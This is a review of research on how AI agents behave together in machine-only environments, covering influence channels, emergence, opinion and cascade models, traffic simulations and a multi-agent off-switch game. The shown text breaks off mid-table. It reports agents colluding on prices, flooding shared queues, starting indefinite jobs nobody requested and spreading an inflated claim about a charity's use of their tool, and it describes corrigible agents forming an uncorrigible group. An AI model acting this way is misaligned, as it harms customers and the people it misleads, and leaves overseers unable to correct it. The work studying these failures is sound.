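# How AI agents behave together in machine-only environments, and what remains unknown

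## What machine-only environments are and how agents affect one another in them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and usually a memory, so that it can act over many steps without a person prompting each one. A machine-only environment is a digital setting where only AI agents act, such as a simulated town, an agent-only forum, a test market, or a set of servers that many agents share. People may build the setting, configure the agents, or watch, but they do not take part. Researchers study how agents in these environments affect one another, and whether a group of agents does things that its members do not do when run alone.

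Few machine-only environments matter much to outsiders yet. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an August report from the AI company's Frontier Red Team, predicts that they will matter more as some institutions mix people and agents and others, where agents are faster or cheaper, become agent-only. Interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes them go well. The forecast has no date and comes from a company that sells agents, so it warrants some skepticism. But the report also describes groups of current models failing in ways that would matter even if the forecast were only partly right.

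### The interaction loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange between two agents, Ash and Flux, that shows the basic mechanism. Both agents used the model Kimi K2.5, ran on separate virtual machines, and could post to the same server on the chat service Discord. A researcher told each agent to act as a relay by responding to every message the other posted with some thoughts and a follow-up question. The researcher then started the exchange by asking how agents coordinate.

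Suppose Ash posts a message on Discord. The software around Flux's model places that message in Flux's context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. Context is everything a model is shown when it chooses its next action, so it also includes Flux's standing instructions, persona and memory files. The model generates a reply that ends in a question, and the harness posts it to Discord. The reply then enters Ash's context, and Ash's model generates an answer. Neither model's weights change during this exchange, so any influence Ash has on Flux passes through Flux's context.

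The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The two agents designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable skill, and Flux started a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. The researcher had asked only for a conversation, though the opening question about coordination may have steered the agents toward designing a protocol.

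Other systems use a more elaborate version of the same loop. The AI Village is a long-running project in which 27 agents, each with its own virtual computer, share a group chat and pursue common goals. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how a turn works. The agent receives a prompt containing its identity, tools, current goal, recent chat, memory file and a little of its computer history. It then takes a single action, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions, it must choose what to add to the memory file, which it condenses when the file grows too long. The next session starts from the condensed version.

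### Four channels of influence

Direct messages are the most obvious way for one agent to affect another, and their effect depends heavily on what the receiving agent's context contains. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, Flux's own Discord posts came back to it tagged with its user ID. Flux took them for posts by a second copy of itself and began to publish its source code so the two could compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

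Through shared files and boards, an agent can affect others that it never addresses. Biologists use the word "stigmergy" for coordination through traces that animals leave in their surroundings. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that leave behind files, tools and records of their actions. Agents can also make a board out of a site that wasn't built as one. Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* (September 2026) reported that, according to researchers, thousands of AI agents had done this with an obscure German wiki.

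Agents can influence one another through prices and scarce resources even without exchanging messages, because a competitor's price enters an agent's context just as a message does. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round, after one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The researchers then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny using the public listings board.

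Agents can also affect one another through a shared queue. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system of limited capacity, with no other means to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar case outside the laboratory, in which crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting sites accidentally knocked some of them offline. Even programs without language models can affect one another through prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other in 2011 until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

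Agents can influence one another slowly through stored memory, which preserves an influence after the moment that produced it and usually drops the doubts attached to it. Kozobarich reports that agents in the AI Village built a web tool that checks eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and wrote into memory that future outreach should include it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Each agent that repeated the claim had read it in memory as settled fact.

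### Copies of one model and human crowds

Thirty agents in a group may all be copies of one another. Agents differ from people in many ways, but this difference has the largest consequences for group behaviour. Developers can duplicate software at almost no cost, and Hammond and colleagues note that the expense of training a leading model can be spread over millions of instances. A population is homogeneous if all its agents run on one model and mixed if they run on several.

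Copies of the same model with similar contexts tend to do similar things. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Duplicate mistakes may do harm, unlike duplicate titles. If thirty people each have an independent one-in-ten chance of making some error, three of them make it on average, and the chance that all thirty do is 1 in 10^30. If thirty agents with the same error rate behave as perfect copies, the average is still three, but nine times in ten none of them errs and one time in ten they all do. A system that can absorb three failures at a time can handle the average number of errors, but it will eventually collapse when all the copies err at once. Real agents fall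 between these extremes. Anthropic expects more variety outside its tests, where agents will have different histories and will not all run on its models.

Similarity might also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy should expect the copy to choose as it does, and should therefore cooperate. But when Anthropic ran a repeated version of the game with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same moment and reduced their total reward.

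### Kinds of environment, and how sealed they are

Machine-only environments come in four broad kinds. In simulations, such as the 25-agent virtual town of Smallville, researchers design the world and can restart it. Agent-only platforms persist over time and host agents with many different owners; the best known is the social network Moltbook. In markets, agents buy, sell or set prices. On shared infrastructure, such as a code repository, a job queue or a cluster of servers, agents meet because their tasks happen to need the same resource. These kinds can overlap, as when a simulated town contains a market.

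*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful classification for understanding how an environment can affect the rest of the world. It sorts economies of AI agents by origin and permeability. Origin is whether people designed the economy on purpose or it arose unplanned as a by-product of wide adoption. Permeability is how far events inside the economy can affect the human economy outside, and the reverse. The two dimensions are independent, and they apply to forums and test environments about as well as to markets.

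| Environment | Origin | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Designed | Nearly sealed, though users can intervene |
| Pricing game run by Anthropic | Designed | Sealed |
| Moltbook | Designed | Open: people outside configure and prompt the agents |
| German wiki described by Lacsina | Unplanned | Open |
| Message board that OpenAI agents set up during a July 2026 security test | Unplanned, inside a designed test | Meant to be sealed |

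Tomašev and colleagues think the present course leads to an unplanned, open agent economy. They also doubt that anyone can seal an agent economy completely, since one with no outside exchange would be worthless. Partial barriers are possible, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on conversion. One firm can wall off its own agents, but the openness of the whole economy also depends on what everyone else does, so tightening the boundary requires many parties to act together. As a warning, they cite the 2010 flash crash, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off. In an open agent economy, a similar crash could spread to people who had never dealt with an agent.

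People also take part in these environments, so "machine-only" is a matter of degree. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had two ways to act unprompted: a check-in every 30 minutes by default, and jobs scheduled for set times. Both were buggy during the study, and even after repairs the agents seldom used them to pursue goals. Humans started most of the agents' actions. It therefore helps to ask how much people contribute to any given environment. They always write the instructions. They may also pick the topic, restart a stalled agent or reply under an agent's name, each of which makes it harder to attribute the group's behaviour to the agents.

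### Emergent behaviour and three checks on it

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) repeats the usual definition of an emergent phenomenon as global behaviour that results when the parts of a system follow local rules and interact. Emergence is easy to find by that standard. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) makes this point with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which four rules are enough to produce patterns that travel across the board.

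Language models need a stricter definition of emergent behaviour because they start out with so much human behaviour. Here it means group behaviour that nobody programmed and that the same agents do not show when run alone. An agent that acts as mayor because its instructions say so does not meet this definition, and neither do 18 agents that would each have typed "mvp-game-loop" when run alone. A high level of activity is not enough either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook adapted to one another very little despite heavy traffic.

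Three checks follow: an isolated baseline, repetition and the absence of human input.

An isolated baseline runs the same agents without contact. How much it reveals about the effect of contact depends on how closely the two conditions otherwise match. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The connected group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The connected group found about three times as many per token, but roughly half of its finds were outside the directories the separate agents had been told to search. Counting only flaws in the directories both groups covered, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token.

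Even a well-matched baseline leaves it unclear whether agents that converge on a norm developed it together or reproduced it from their training data. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of this "thin line between emergence and retrieval." Retrieval is the better explanation if isolated agents state the same norm, but even if they don't, the conversation may only have prompted the agents to reproduce a familiar script.

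A small variation in one agent can change the course of an entire simulation, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. Experiments therefore need to be repeated, since one run may be a poor guide to the next. Najarro and colleagues say a result should also hold when incidental features of the set-up change, because otherwise it may be an artefact of them. The order in which agents take turns would be one such feature. Researchers can run these checks in controlled experiments if they have enough computing power, but they cannot rerun events on a live platform.

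The absence of human input is the easiest of the three to take for granted. Shapira and colleagues had by accident seen agents replying to each other, apparently without end, and the owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make the agents write more. The relay between Ash and Flux was the last of four deliberate attempts to reproduce the original exchange. On a public platform, nobody may be able to detect such intervention. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) argues that, without a method to separate the two, an observer of Moltbook's much-quoted discussions of machine consciousness cannot tell the output of autonomous agents from a performance by operators who had noticed that such posts draw attention.

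### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The standard vocabulary for harmful group behaviour comes from Hammond and colleagues, who sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to choose compatible actions. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. On the same simulated road, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each trained copy followed a valid rule, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

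Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome among agents with different but overlapping objectives where another outcome would make at least one party better off and none worse off. Wars are examples, and so is overfishing a lake. Overfishing is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does so.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price-fixing at the expense of customers. Agents can collude without intending to or exchanging messages, so the sellers that match each other's prices to the penny count as colluding. Whether coordination is a success or a failure depends on what the group is for, and the same matching of behaviour would be welcome among cars.

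Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to decrease as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, and a more capable agent pursues its objective more effectively. Some failures fit none of these three categories. For example, Ash and Flux questioned each other for nine days, which wasted computing time but didn't defeat anyone's goal or benefit the agents at anyone's expense. Hammond and colleagues classify failures caused by incompetence or vulnerability separately, under risk factors such as feedback loops and the spread of errors through a network.

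*Same Method, Different Task* argues that language-model agents cannot cooperate or defect at all. On its account, only parties with something at stake can do either, and these agents are sophisticated but "disinterested". If so, a simulated dilemma may reproduce the moves of a human one without the stakes that make it a dilemma. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses agents as stand-ins for people. It matters less to an automated seller's customers, who pay the higher price whether or not the seller has anything to lose.

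## Predicting a group from measurements of a single agent

Developers usually test agents one at a time, so it would be convenient if they could also use those tests to predict what a thousand agents will do together. This kind of prediction rarely works with people, because researchers can't put the same person in the same situation twice. With a language model, researchers can describe a social situation in a prompt, record the answer, clear the context and repeat the test as often as they like.

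Researchers first query one agent many times in each of a range of situations, such as when 10, 20 or 30 of its 49 peers favour an option. They then fit a curve to the answers, which gives the probability of each choice in each situation. Finally, they calculate what a population will do if every member follows that curve. The calculation usually relies on mean-field theory, in which each agent responds to the average state of the others. In their review *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain that the simplest version assumes that all agents are equivalent and that each interacts with every other. Copies of one model meet the first assumption much more closely than people do.

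### A choice between two meaningless options

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) applies the method to groups with nothing at stake. Each agent starts with one of two opinions, "k" or "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of the other agents and their current opinions, then chooses which opinion to support. The prompt does not mention majorities or agreement. The agent has no memory of earlier steps and does not see its own current opinion. The researchers used letters because models strongly prefer "yes" to "no", and they swapped the two letters at random to cancel any weaker preference.

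In groups of 50, with an average of ten turns per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

The difference comes down to how strongly each model follows a majority. Let m be the number of agents that hold the first opinion minus the number that hold the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then approximately

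P(m) = (tanh(βm) + 1)/2

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. If β is 0, the agent picks at random. As β grows, it follows ever slimmer majorities. Suppose 30 agents out of 50 favour the first option, so that m = 0.2. An agent with β = 1.5 picks that option 65% of the time, and one with β = 4 picks it 83% of the time.

Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, each of which tends to line up with the rest, so De Marzo and his co-authors could borrow results that physicists had already worked out. When an agent updates in a group with average m, its new opinion is on average tanh(βm). The group's average therefore stops moving when it reaches a value m* that satisfies

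m* = tanh(βm*)

An even split always satisfies this equation, but it only lasts if β is below 1. When m is close to zero, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm. With β = 0.8, a small lead of 0.10 produces new choices that average 0.08, and the lead dies out. With β = 1.5, the same lead produces choices that average 0.15, and it grows until it levels off at m* of about 0.86, where 93% of the agents hold the same opinion.

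Unanimity requires a larger β. At β = 1.5, each agent still picks the minority option about 7% of the time. If we treat the agents as independent, the probability that all of them agree at any given moment is about 3% for a group of 50 and less than 1 in 10^31 for a group of 1,000.

De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold value of β for full coordination near (ln N)/2, where N is the size of the group. A rough argument shows why. In a group that already agrees, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so N agents produce about N × e^(−2β) dissenters per round. That number equals 1 when β = (ln N)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time needed to reach unanimity grows with the logarithm of the group's size above the threshold and exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold will in practice never become unanimous. The threshold is approximate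 because the paper's derivation drops a constant that would raise it by about 0.35.

### How large a group can agree

For most of the models, β fell as the group grew. The threshold rises with group size, so the two eventually meet. The group size at which they meet is the model's critical group size.

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
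| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

The researchers also let groups split whenever they failed to agree. A group of 150 Llama agents kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to stay together, and one stable subgroup had 25 members.

*Science Advances* published the study in August 2026. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) gives the same critical sizes in its account of the study. However, the models all date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the evidence on large groups is limited. The coordination time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

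De Marzo told Öz that every model tested follows the same mathematical law, with only one number, β, changing between them. But the 2025 preprint reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve, and that two of five rewordings of the prompt gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve. It seems safer to treat β as specific to a combination of model, prompt and group size.

Researchers disagree about why β falls in larger groups. To test whether models lose count of long lists, De Marzo and his co-authors asked them to name the more frequent letter in a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly follows majorities, was right at least 80% of the time in close cases, even with 501 letters. The researchers concluded that the weakness comes from the social nature of the task. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gave GPT-4o the tally of opinions in the prompt and found that β no longer fell with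 group size, which suggests that the problem was reading the list. Both results make sense if a model can count when asked to, but doesn't count when asked only which opinion it supports.

Newer models may have no such limit. Itkin found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified even weak majorities perfectly at every group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports supplementary tests of three other recent models, in which β stayed stable or rose slightly in groups of 20 to 500.

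The limit on group size depends on the criterion used. Itkin also lists DeepSeek's chat model as having no critical size, because its β stays flat at about 1.9, above Itkin's threshold of 1 for a lasting majority to form. By the stricter (ln N)/2 criterion, a model with β = 1.9 would struggle to reach unanimity in groups of more than about 45.

### When the agents have a preference

Most real choices are not between "k" and "z". De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 model, on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. One extra number was enough to describe nearly all of the results:

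P(m) = (tanh(β(m + h)) + 1)/2

Here h is the model's bias towards the first opinion. If β is above 1 and h is close enough to zero, the equation for the group has two stable solutions, and in one of them most agents hold the opinion the model is biased against. With β = 2, for example, this happens when h is between about −0.27 and 0.27.

The simulations were consistent with this. When 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on the first. When 45 of the 50 started with the second, almost every run ended with the second. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, where the bias is stronger, the group ended up favouring renewables from any starting point. So even a perfect measurement of a single agent may only narrow the outcome to two possibilities, and predicting which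 one occurs also requires knowing where the group starts.

The theory also predicts how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, it takes to flip a group, and the observed numbers clustered around the predictions. In one test, 35 stubborn agents flipped a group of 50, which stayed flipped after the stubborn agents left. The paper calls such outcomes "collective misalignment", by which it means only that a group has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The opinion need not be harmful. For example, one of the pairs was cats and dogs.

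### Cascades on a network

In these experiments every agent sees every other agent's choice. On a social network, an agent sees only the accounts it follows, and some agents follow many more than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (November 2026), Baumann and Starnini asked whether the method still works on such networks. They looked at information cascades, in which some agents share a post, their contacts share it in turn, and so on.

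The researchers simulated 1,000 agents that all ran mistral:7b, a small open-weight model. They used four one-sentence posts, two about limiting or stopping migration, one about defunding the police and one about the right to own a gun. They also used three types of network. Two were random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with an average of five. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had far more. The researchers generated many versions of each network, and the best-connected agent in any of them had 155 contacts.

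Each run starts with a few randomly chosen agents that share the post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts share it, the program asks the agent whether it will share it too. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user that tries to maximize engagement, shows the post, and states that m of the k peers the agent follows support the post. A yes is final, but an agent that answers no is asked again when another contact shares. The run ends when no new agents share in a round.

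To predict the outcome, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m,k), the probability that an agent says yes in a single decision when m of its k contacts have shared. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

An agent with three sharing contacts has usually had three chances to say yes, so f(3,k) alone understates the probability that it has shared by then. The probability that it has shared is 1 minus the probability that it declined every time:

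F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k))

Suppose the agent's chances of sharing at its first three exposures are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. It declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, so it shares at least once with probability 0.568.

The rest is a mean-field calculation much like the one for m*. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. From q, the researchers calculate how many of an agent's k contacts are likely to have shared, and use F to convert that into the agent's probability of sharing. Averaging over the network gives a new value of q. They repeat this from q = 0 until q stops changing, then use the final value to calculate the final size of the cascade.

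The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points, on all three networks. On the sparsest network, the gun post barely spread when very few agents shared it at the start, but it reached about 73% of the population when about 1.6% did. The other three posts spread gradually on that network, with no sudden jump.

Group behavior can be emergent even when it is predictable from measurements of single agents. The theory calculates a cascade from the answers of one agent at a time, but in this simulation a cascade can happen only among connected agents, because an agent without contacts never receives the post.

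### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

The probability that an agent said yes was at most 1% when it saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post, and between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when it saw 20 of its 100 contacts share. The fraction is the same in both cases, so the model must respond partly to the number of sharers. But the number can't be the only factor, because agents with 20 contacts needed roughly 6 sharers (about a third of their contacts) before a yes became more likely than a no, while agents with 152 contacts needed roughly 15 (about a tenth). The measurements don't show what in the model causes this pattern.

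Repeated exposure widens the gap. Once 20% of its contacts have shared, an agent with 100 contacts has had 20 chances to share, while an agent with 10 contacts has had two. Even if both kinds of agent shared 5% of the time at each exposure, 64% of the well-connected agents would have shared by then, compared with only 10% of the others.

Baumann and Starnini regard this as consistent with the earlier finding that models follow the majority less strongly in larger groups, but the resemblance is fairly loose. In both studies, an agent's response depends on how many others it sees. However, larger groups made the older models' choices more random, whereas they made mistral:7b more willing to share at a given fraction.

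Most earlier predictions gave every agent the same response curve. To find out how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini averaged their measured curves over all the different numbers of contacts in a network and predicted the cascades again. The new predictions were badly wrong for the network with hubs. Each number of contacts counted once in the average, however many agents had it, so the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts supplied 94% of the weight. The average agent therefore behaved almost like a hub and shared far too easily. The theory predicted that 1% of agents or fewer would need to share a post at the start for it to spread across the network, but the true figure was between 4% and 13%.

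Averages can also be wrong in the other direction. On the sparsest network, an agent that saw one of its three contacts share the gun post said yes 82% of the time. The average curve gave 45%, so the theory did not predict the cascade.

Weighting the average reduces the error in the predicted final size of a cascade but doesn't eliminate it. Across all posts and networks, the mean error was 14 percentage points with a plain average of the curves. It fell to 9 points when the researchers weighted each curve by how many agents it applied to, and to about 8 when they weighted it by how often a cascade would reach such agents.

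They also tried a curve measured in one large group, as De Marzo and his co-authors had done, but this did even worse. An agent with three contacts, one of which has shared, sees a third of its contacts share. In a group of 155, a third is about 52 sharers, which is easily enough to persuade the model. If the curve is applied by fraction, every post spreads through every network almost immediately. If it is applied by number, hardly any post spreads at all, because an agent with three contacts can never see 52 of them share.

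There is also no simple correction factor, because the direction of the error depends on the post. Errors matter most near the tipping point. If each additional link to a sharer leads to 0.9 more such links on average, a small initial error grows tenfold as it spreads (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). This makes whether a post will take off the hardest thing to predict, though it is usually what people most want to know.

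Itkin found a related problem in a different way. A model that replaces every agent with one average agent becomes more accurate as the population grows if all agents see the same signal, such as a global trending list. If separate communities see different signals, its error levels off but does not disappear. This pattern held for response curves taken from 12 of 13 sets of model answers.

### How much the match proves

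The close match between prediction and simulation was expected, as Baumann and Starnini say themselves. Each simulated agent's prompt contains only the post, m and k, and the agent answers without memory. The researchers had already measured how often the model answers yes to exactly that prompt, so little besides sampling error and the approximations in the network theory could have made the predictions wrong. The more informative result is that predictions fail when they leave out the number of contacts, because nobody could have known this without measuring it.

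Even so, the match was not perfect. The post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, and on both random networks the simulation came closer to the prediction from the averaged curve. The study also used only one small model, one prompt and four posts. The gun post behaved differently from the others on the sparse network, and the researchers did not test whether rewording it would change that.

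A correct prediction can also reveal nothing about the agents if agents that behave at random would produce the same result. Itkin gives an example from EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models play households that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The simulation had attracted attention for reproducing Okun's law, which links higher unemployment to lower output. But output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many agents work. When Itkin had the agents decide by coin toss, the correlation was −0.998, stronger than the published −0.918.

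De Marzo is similarly careful about his own experiment. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, he called majority-following a basic ingredient of coordination but warned against treating it as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks. He also said that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That seems right if the agents gain by agreeing, but not in a social dilemma.

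### Agents that write, remember and act

Outside these experiments, agents exchange more than yes or no. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 groups whose members sent each other short written arguments. In a typical group, 32 agents with different personas discussed a maths problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Some pairs of agents were friendly and others unfriendly, and each agent received its messages sorted into those from friendly agents and those from unfriendly ones. The researchers fitted a rule in which an agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning and its contacts' positions, but not on the arguments they give.

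The rule predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy, where guessing scores about 50%. When the researchers gave it only the opening opinions and let it run for all eight rounds, accuracy fell to between 61% and 77%. It did about as well for a mixed group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, contacts and question, and the runs often ended in different kinds of outcome, such as a lasting split in one and a clear majority in another. The rule was better at predicting how common each outcome would be across many groups, with an average error of three to five percentage points. This makes it much more useful to someone who runs thousands of groups than to someone who depends on one.

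Written messages also make it harder to decide what to measure. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real? (2026)* found that when neighbours state their opinions as numbers, a group's influence on an agent can be predicted by scaling up the influence of one neighbour, which is easy to test. A group that agreed swayed an agent about three times as much as one neighbour did. But across 15 models whose neighbours wrote free text, those that a single neighbour swayed more tended to be swayed less by a group. One DeepSeek model responded strongly to one neighbour and hardly at all to the group.

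The repeated-exposure formula assumes that each decision is independent of the last, so it fails when an agent's memory of earlier decisions affects later ones. In the earlier example, an agent with chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 shared with probability 0.568. If the agent remembered its first refusal and never changed its mind, the probability would be 0.1. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge this limitation. The groups that El and colleagues studied don't show how memory would affect the result, because each agent saw only the latest round of messages.

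When Itkin gave a DeepSeek model a controlled history of past interactions, the last few clearly affected the model's attitude, but earlier ones did not matter. A forecaster could add those few to the measurement, so short memories may be manageable. Long memories would take far more queries. Two million queries, at 200 per situation, cover about 10,000 situations. If ten remembered yes-or-no events could each affect the answer, each situation would have 1,024 possible histories, and the same precision could take about two billion queries per post.

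Long runs are also hard to forecast, because errors in each round's forecast carry into the next. Itkin shows that these errors stay bounded if the group's dynamics tend to shrink them. But if each round enlarges an error by 20%, as can happen in chaotic systems, an initial error of 1% grows to 38% after 20 rounds.

Tools and a changeable environment create a different problem, because the method requires a list of situations to measure and agents can add to that list. An agent with tools can write a file, start a scheduled job or set up a message board, and other agents then respond to things that did not exist when the researchers took their measurements. Measuring how Ash or Flux replies to a chat message, for example, would not have covered the protocol and the scheduled job that came out of their exchange. Neither De Marzo and his co-authors nor Baumann and Starnini let their agents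 create new situations in this way.

Baumann and Starnini suggest refining the measurement in stages, from one response curve to one for each persona to a rule that takes the agent's history into account, until prediction and simulation agree. The remaining gap between the two at each stage would show how predictable that agent design is. But this requires a simulation to compare against, and a simulation of agents that act on the open internet would have to include whatever they might find or build there.

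## Formal reasons why a group can behave unlike its members

Knowing exactly how each agent behaves may not be enough to predict how a group behaves, even when the agents cannot create new situations. Theorists have given three arguments for this, which differ a lot in how much they prove. First, a group may lack a property that all its members have, such as a willingness to accept correction. Second, agents that learn from one another may change in ways that nobody can forecast. Third, a model's behaviour may depend on the combination of its training and the agents around it, so studying either alone would be misleading.

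### Cautious drivers and traffic jams

In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230-metre circular track at about 30 km/h while keeping a safe distance. Stop-and-go waves formed even though the track had no bottleneck. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated the same track with the language model GLM-4-Flash driving each car.

Every half second, each model received its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, how quickly that gap was closing and a five-second history. It chose how much to speed up or slow down, and a safety program adjusted the choice to prevent collisions. When a standard traffic formula controlled all 22 cars instead, they circulated at 28 km/h with almost no differences in speed. With the models driving, the average speed fell to about 20 km/h and the standard deviation rose to 7.6 km/h, as waves of braking moved backwards around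 the track.

Few of the individual decisions looked dangerous, and the models' written reasoning consistently addressed safety. At one moment, three cars were moving at the same speed with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. Two models slowed their cars by 0.1 m/s, while the third, whose car had the smallest gap, sped up by 0.5 m/s. Cars in similar positions made opposite choices in 18% of that run's decision cycles. According to Qi and Guan, such disagreements shorten some gaps until the safety program brakes hard, which forces the car behind to brake too and starts a wave.

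How many model-driven cars it takes to start the waves depends on how crowded the track is:

| Cars on the track | Model-driven cars needed for waves |
|---|---|
| 10 | No waves even with all 10 |
| 14 | About 11 |
| 18 | About 9 |
| 22 | About 5 |

On the fullest track, four model-driven cars caused congestion in 3 of 10 runs, five in 6 of 11, and six in all 10. Every run with five ended with traffic either flowing freely or clearly congested, and even someone who knew the drivers' habits perfectly could only have given roughly even odds on which it would be.

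No model was tested driving alone, so the closest comparison is the ten-car fleet, which never jammed. The waves therefore seem to come from the crowded group and its safety program, and a test of one driver on an open road would not have revealed them. It is less clear that the waves have much to do with language models. Qi and Guan showed that random noise, delayed reactions and fixed differences between drivers did not produce comparable waves. But in those tests a formula still drove the cars, and the main formula strongly smooths out disturbances. They did not try replacing the model with a simple program that picks at random from the speed changes the model had made. If that program caused the same waves, erratic control of any kind would explain them.

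### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

Their model extends *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a single agent is unsure whether an action would help or harm people. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The action is worth u, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. If the human never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting, because the human would block the action whenever u was negative. To allow for mistakes, the model has the human approve the action with probability

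e^(u/r) / (e^(u/r) + 1)

where r measures how error-prone the human is. When r = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. An agent that is confident enough will not want to take that chance. If its belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait only when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2r)

If σ and r are both 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent with a mean above 0.5 acts without asking, and one with a mean below −0.5 switches itself off.

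Agrawal and colleagues add a second agent with its own action and have one human oversee both. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs. They receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. An agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when the other agent is off. The group definition uses Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium contains an agent that would do worse by waiting.

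In the main example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. Each cell below gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
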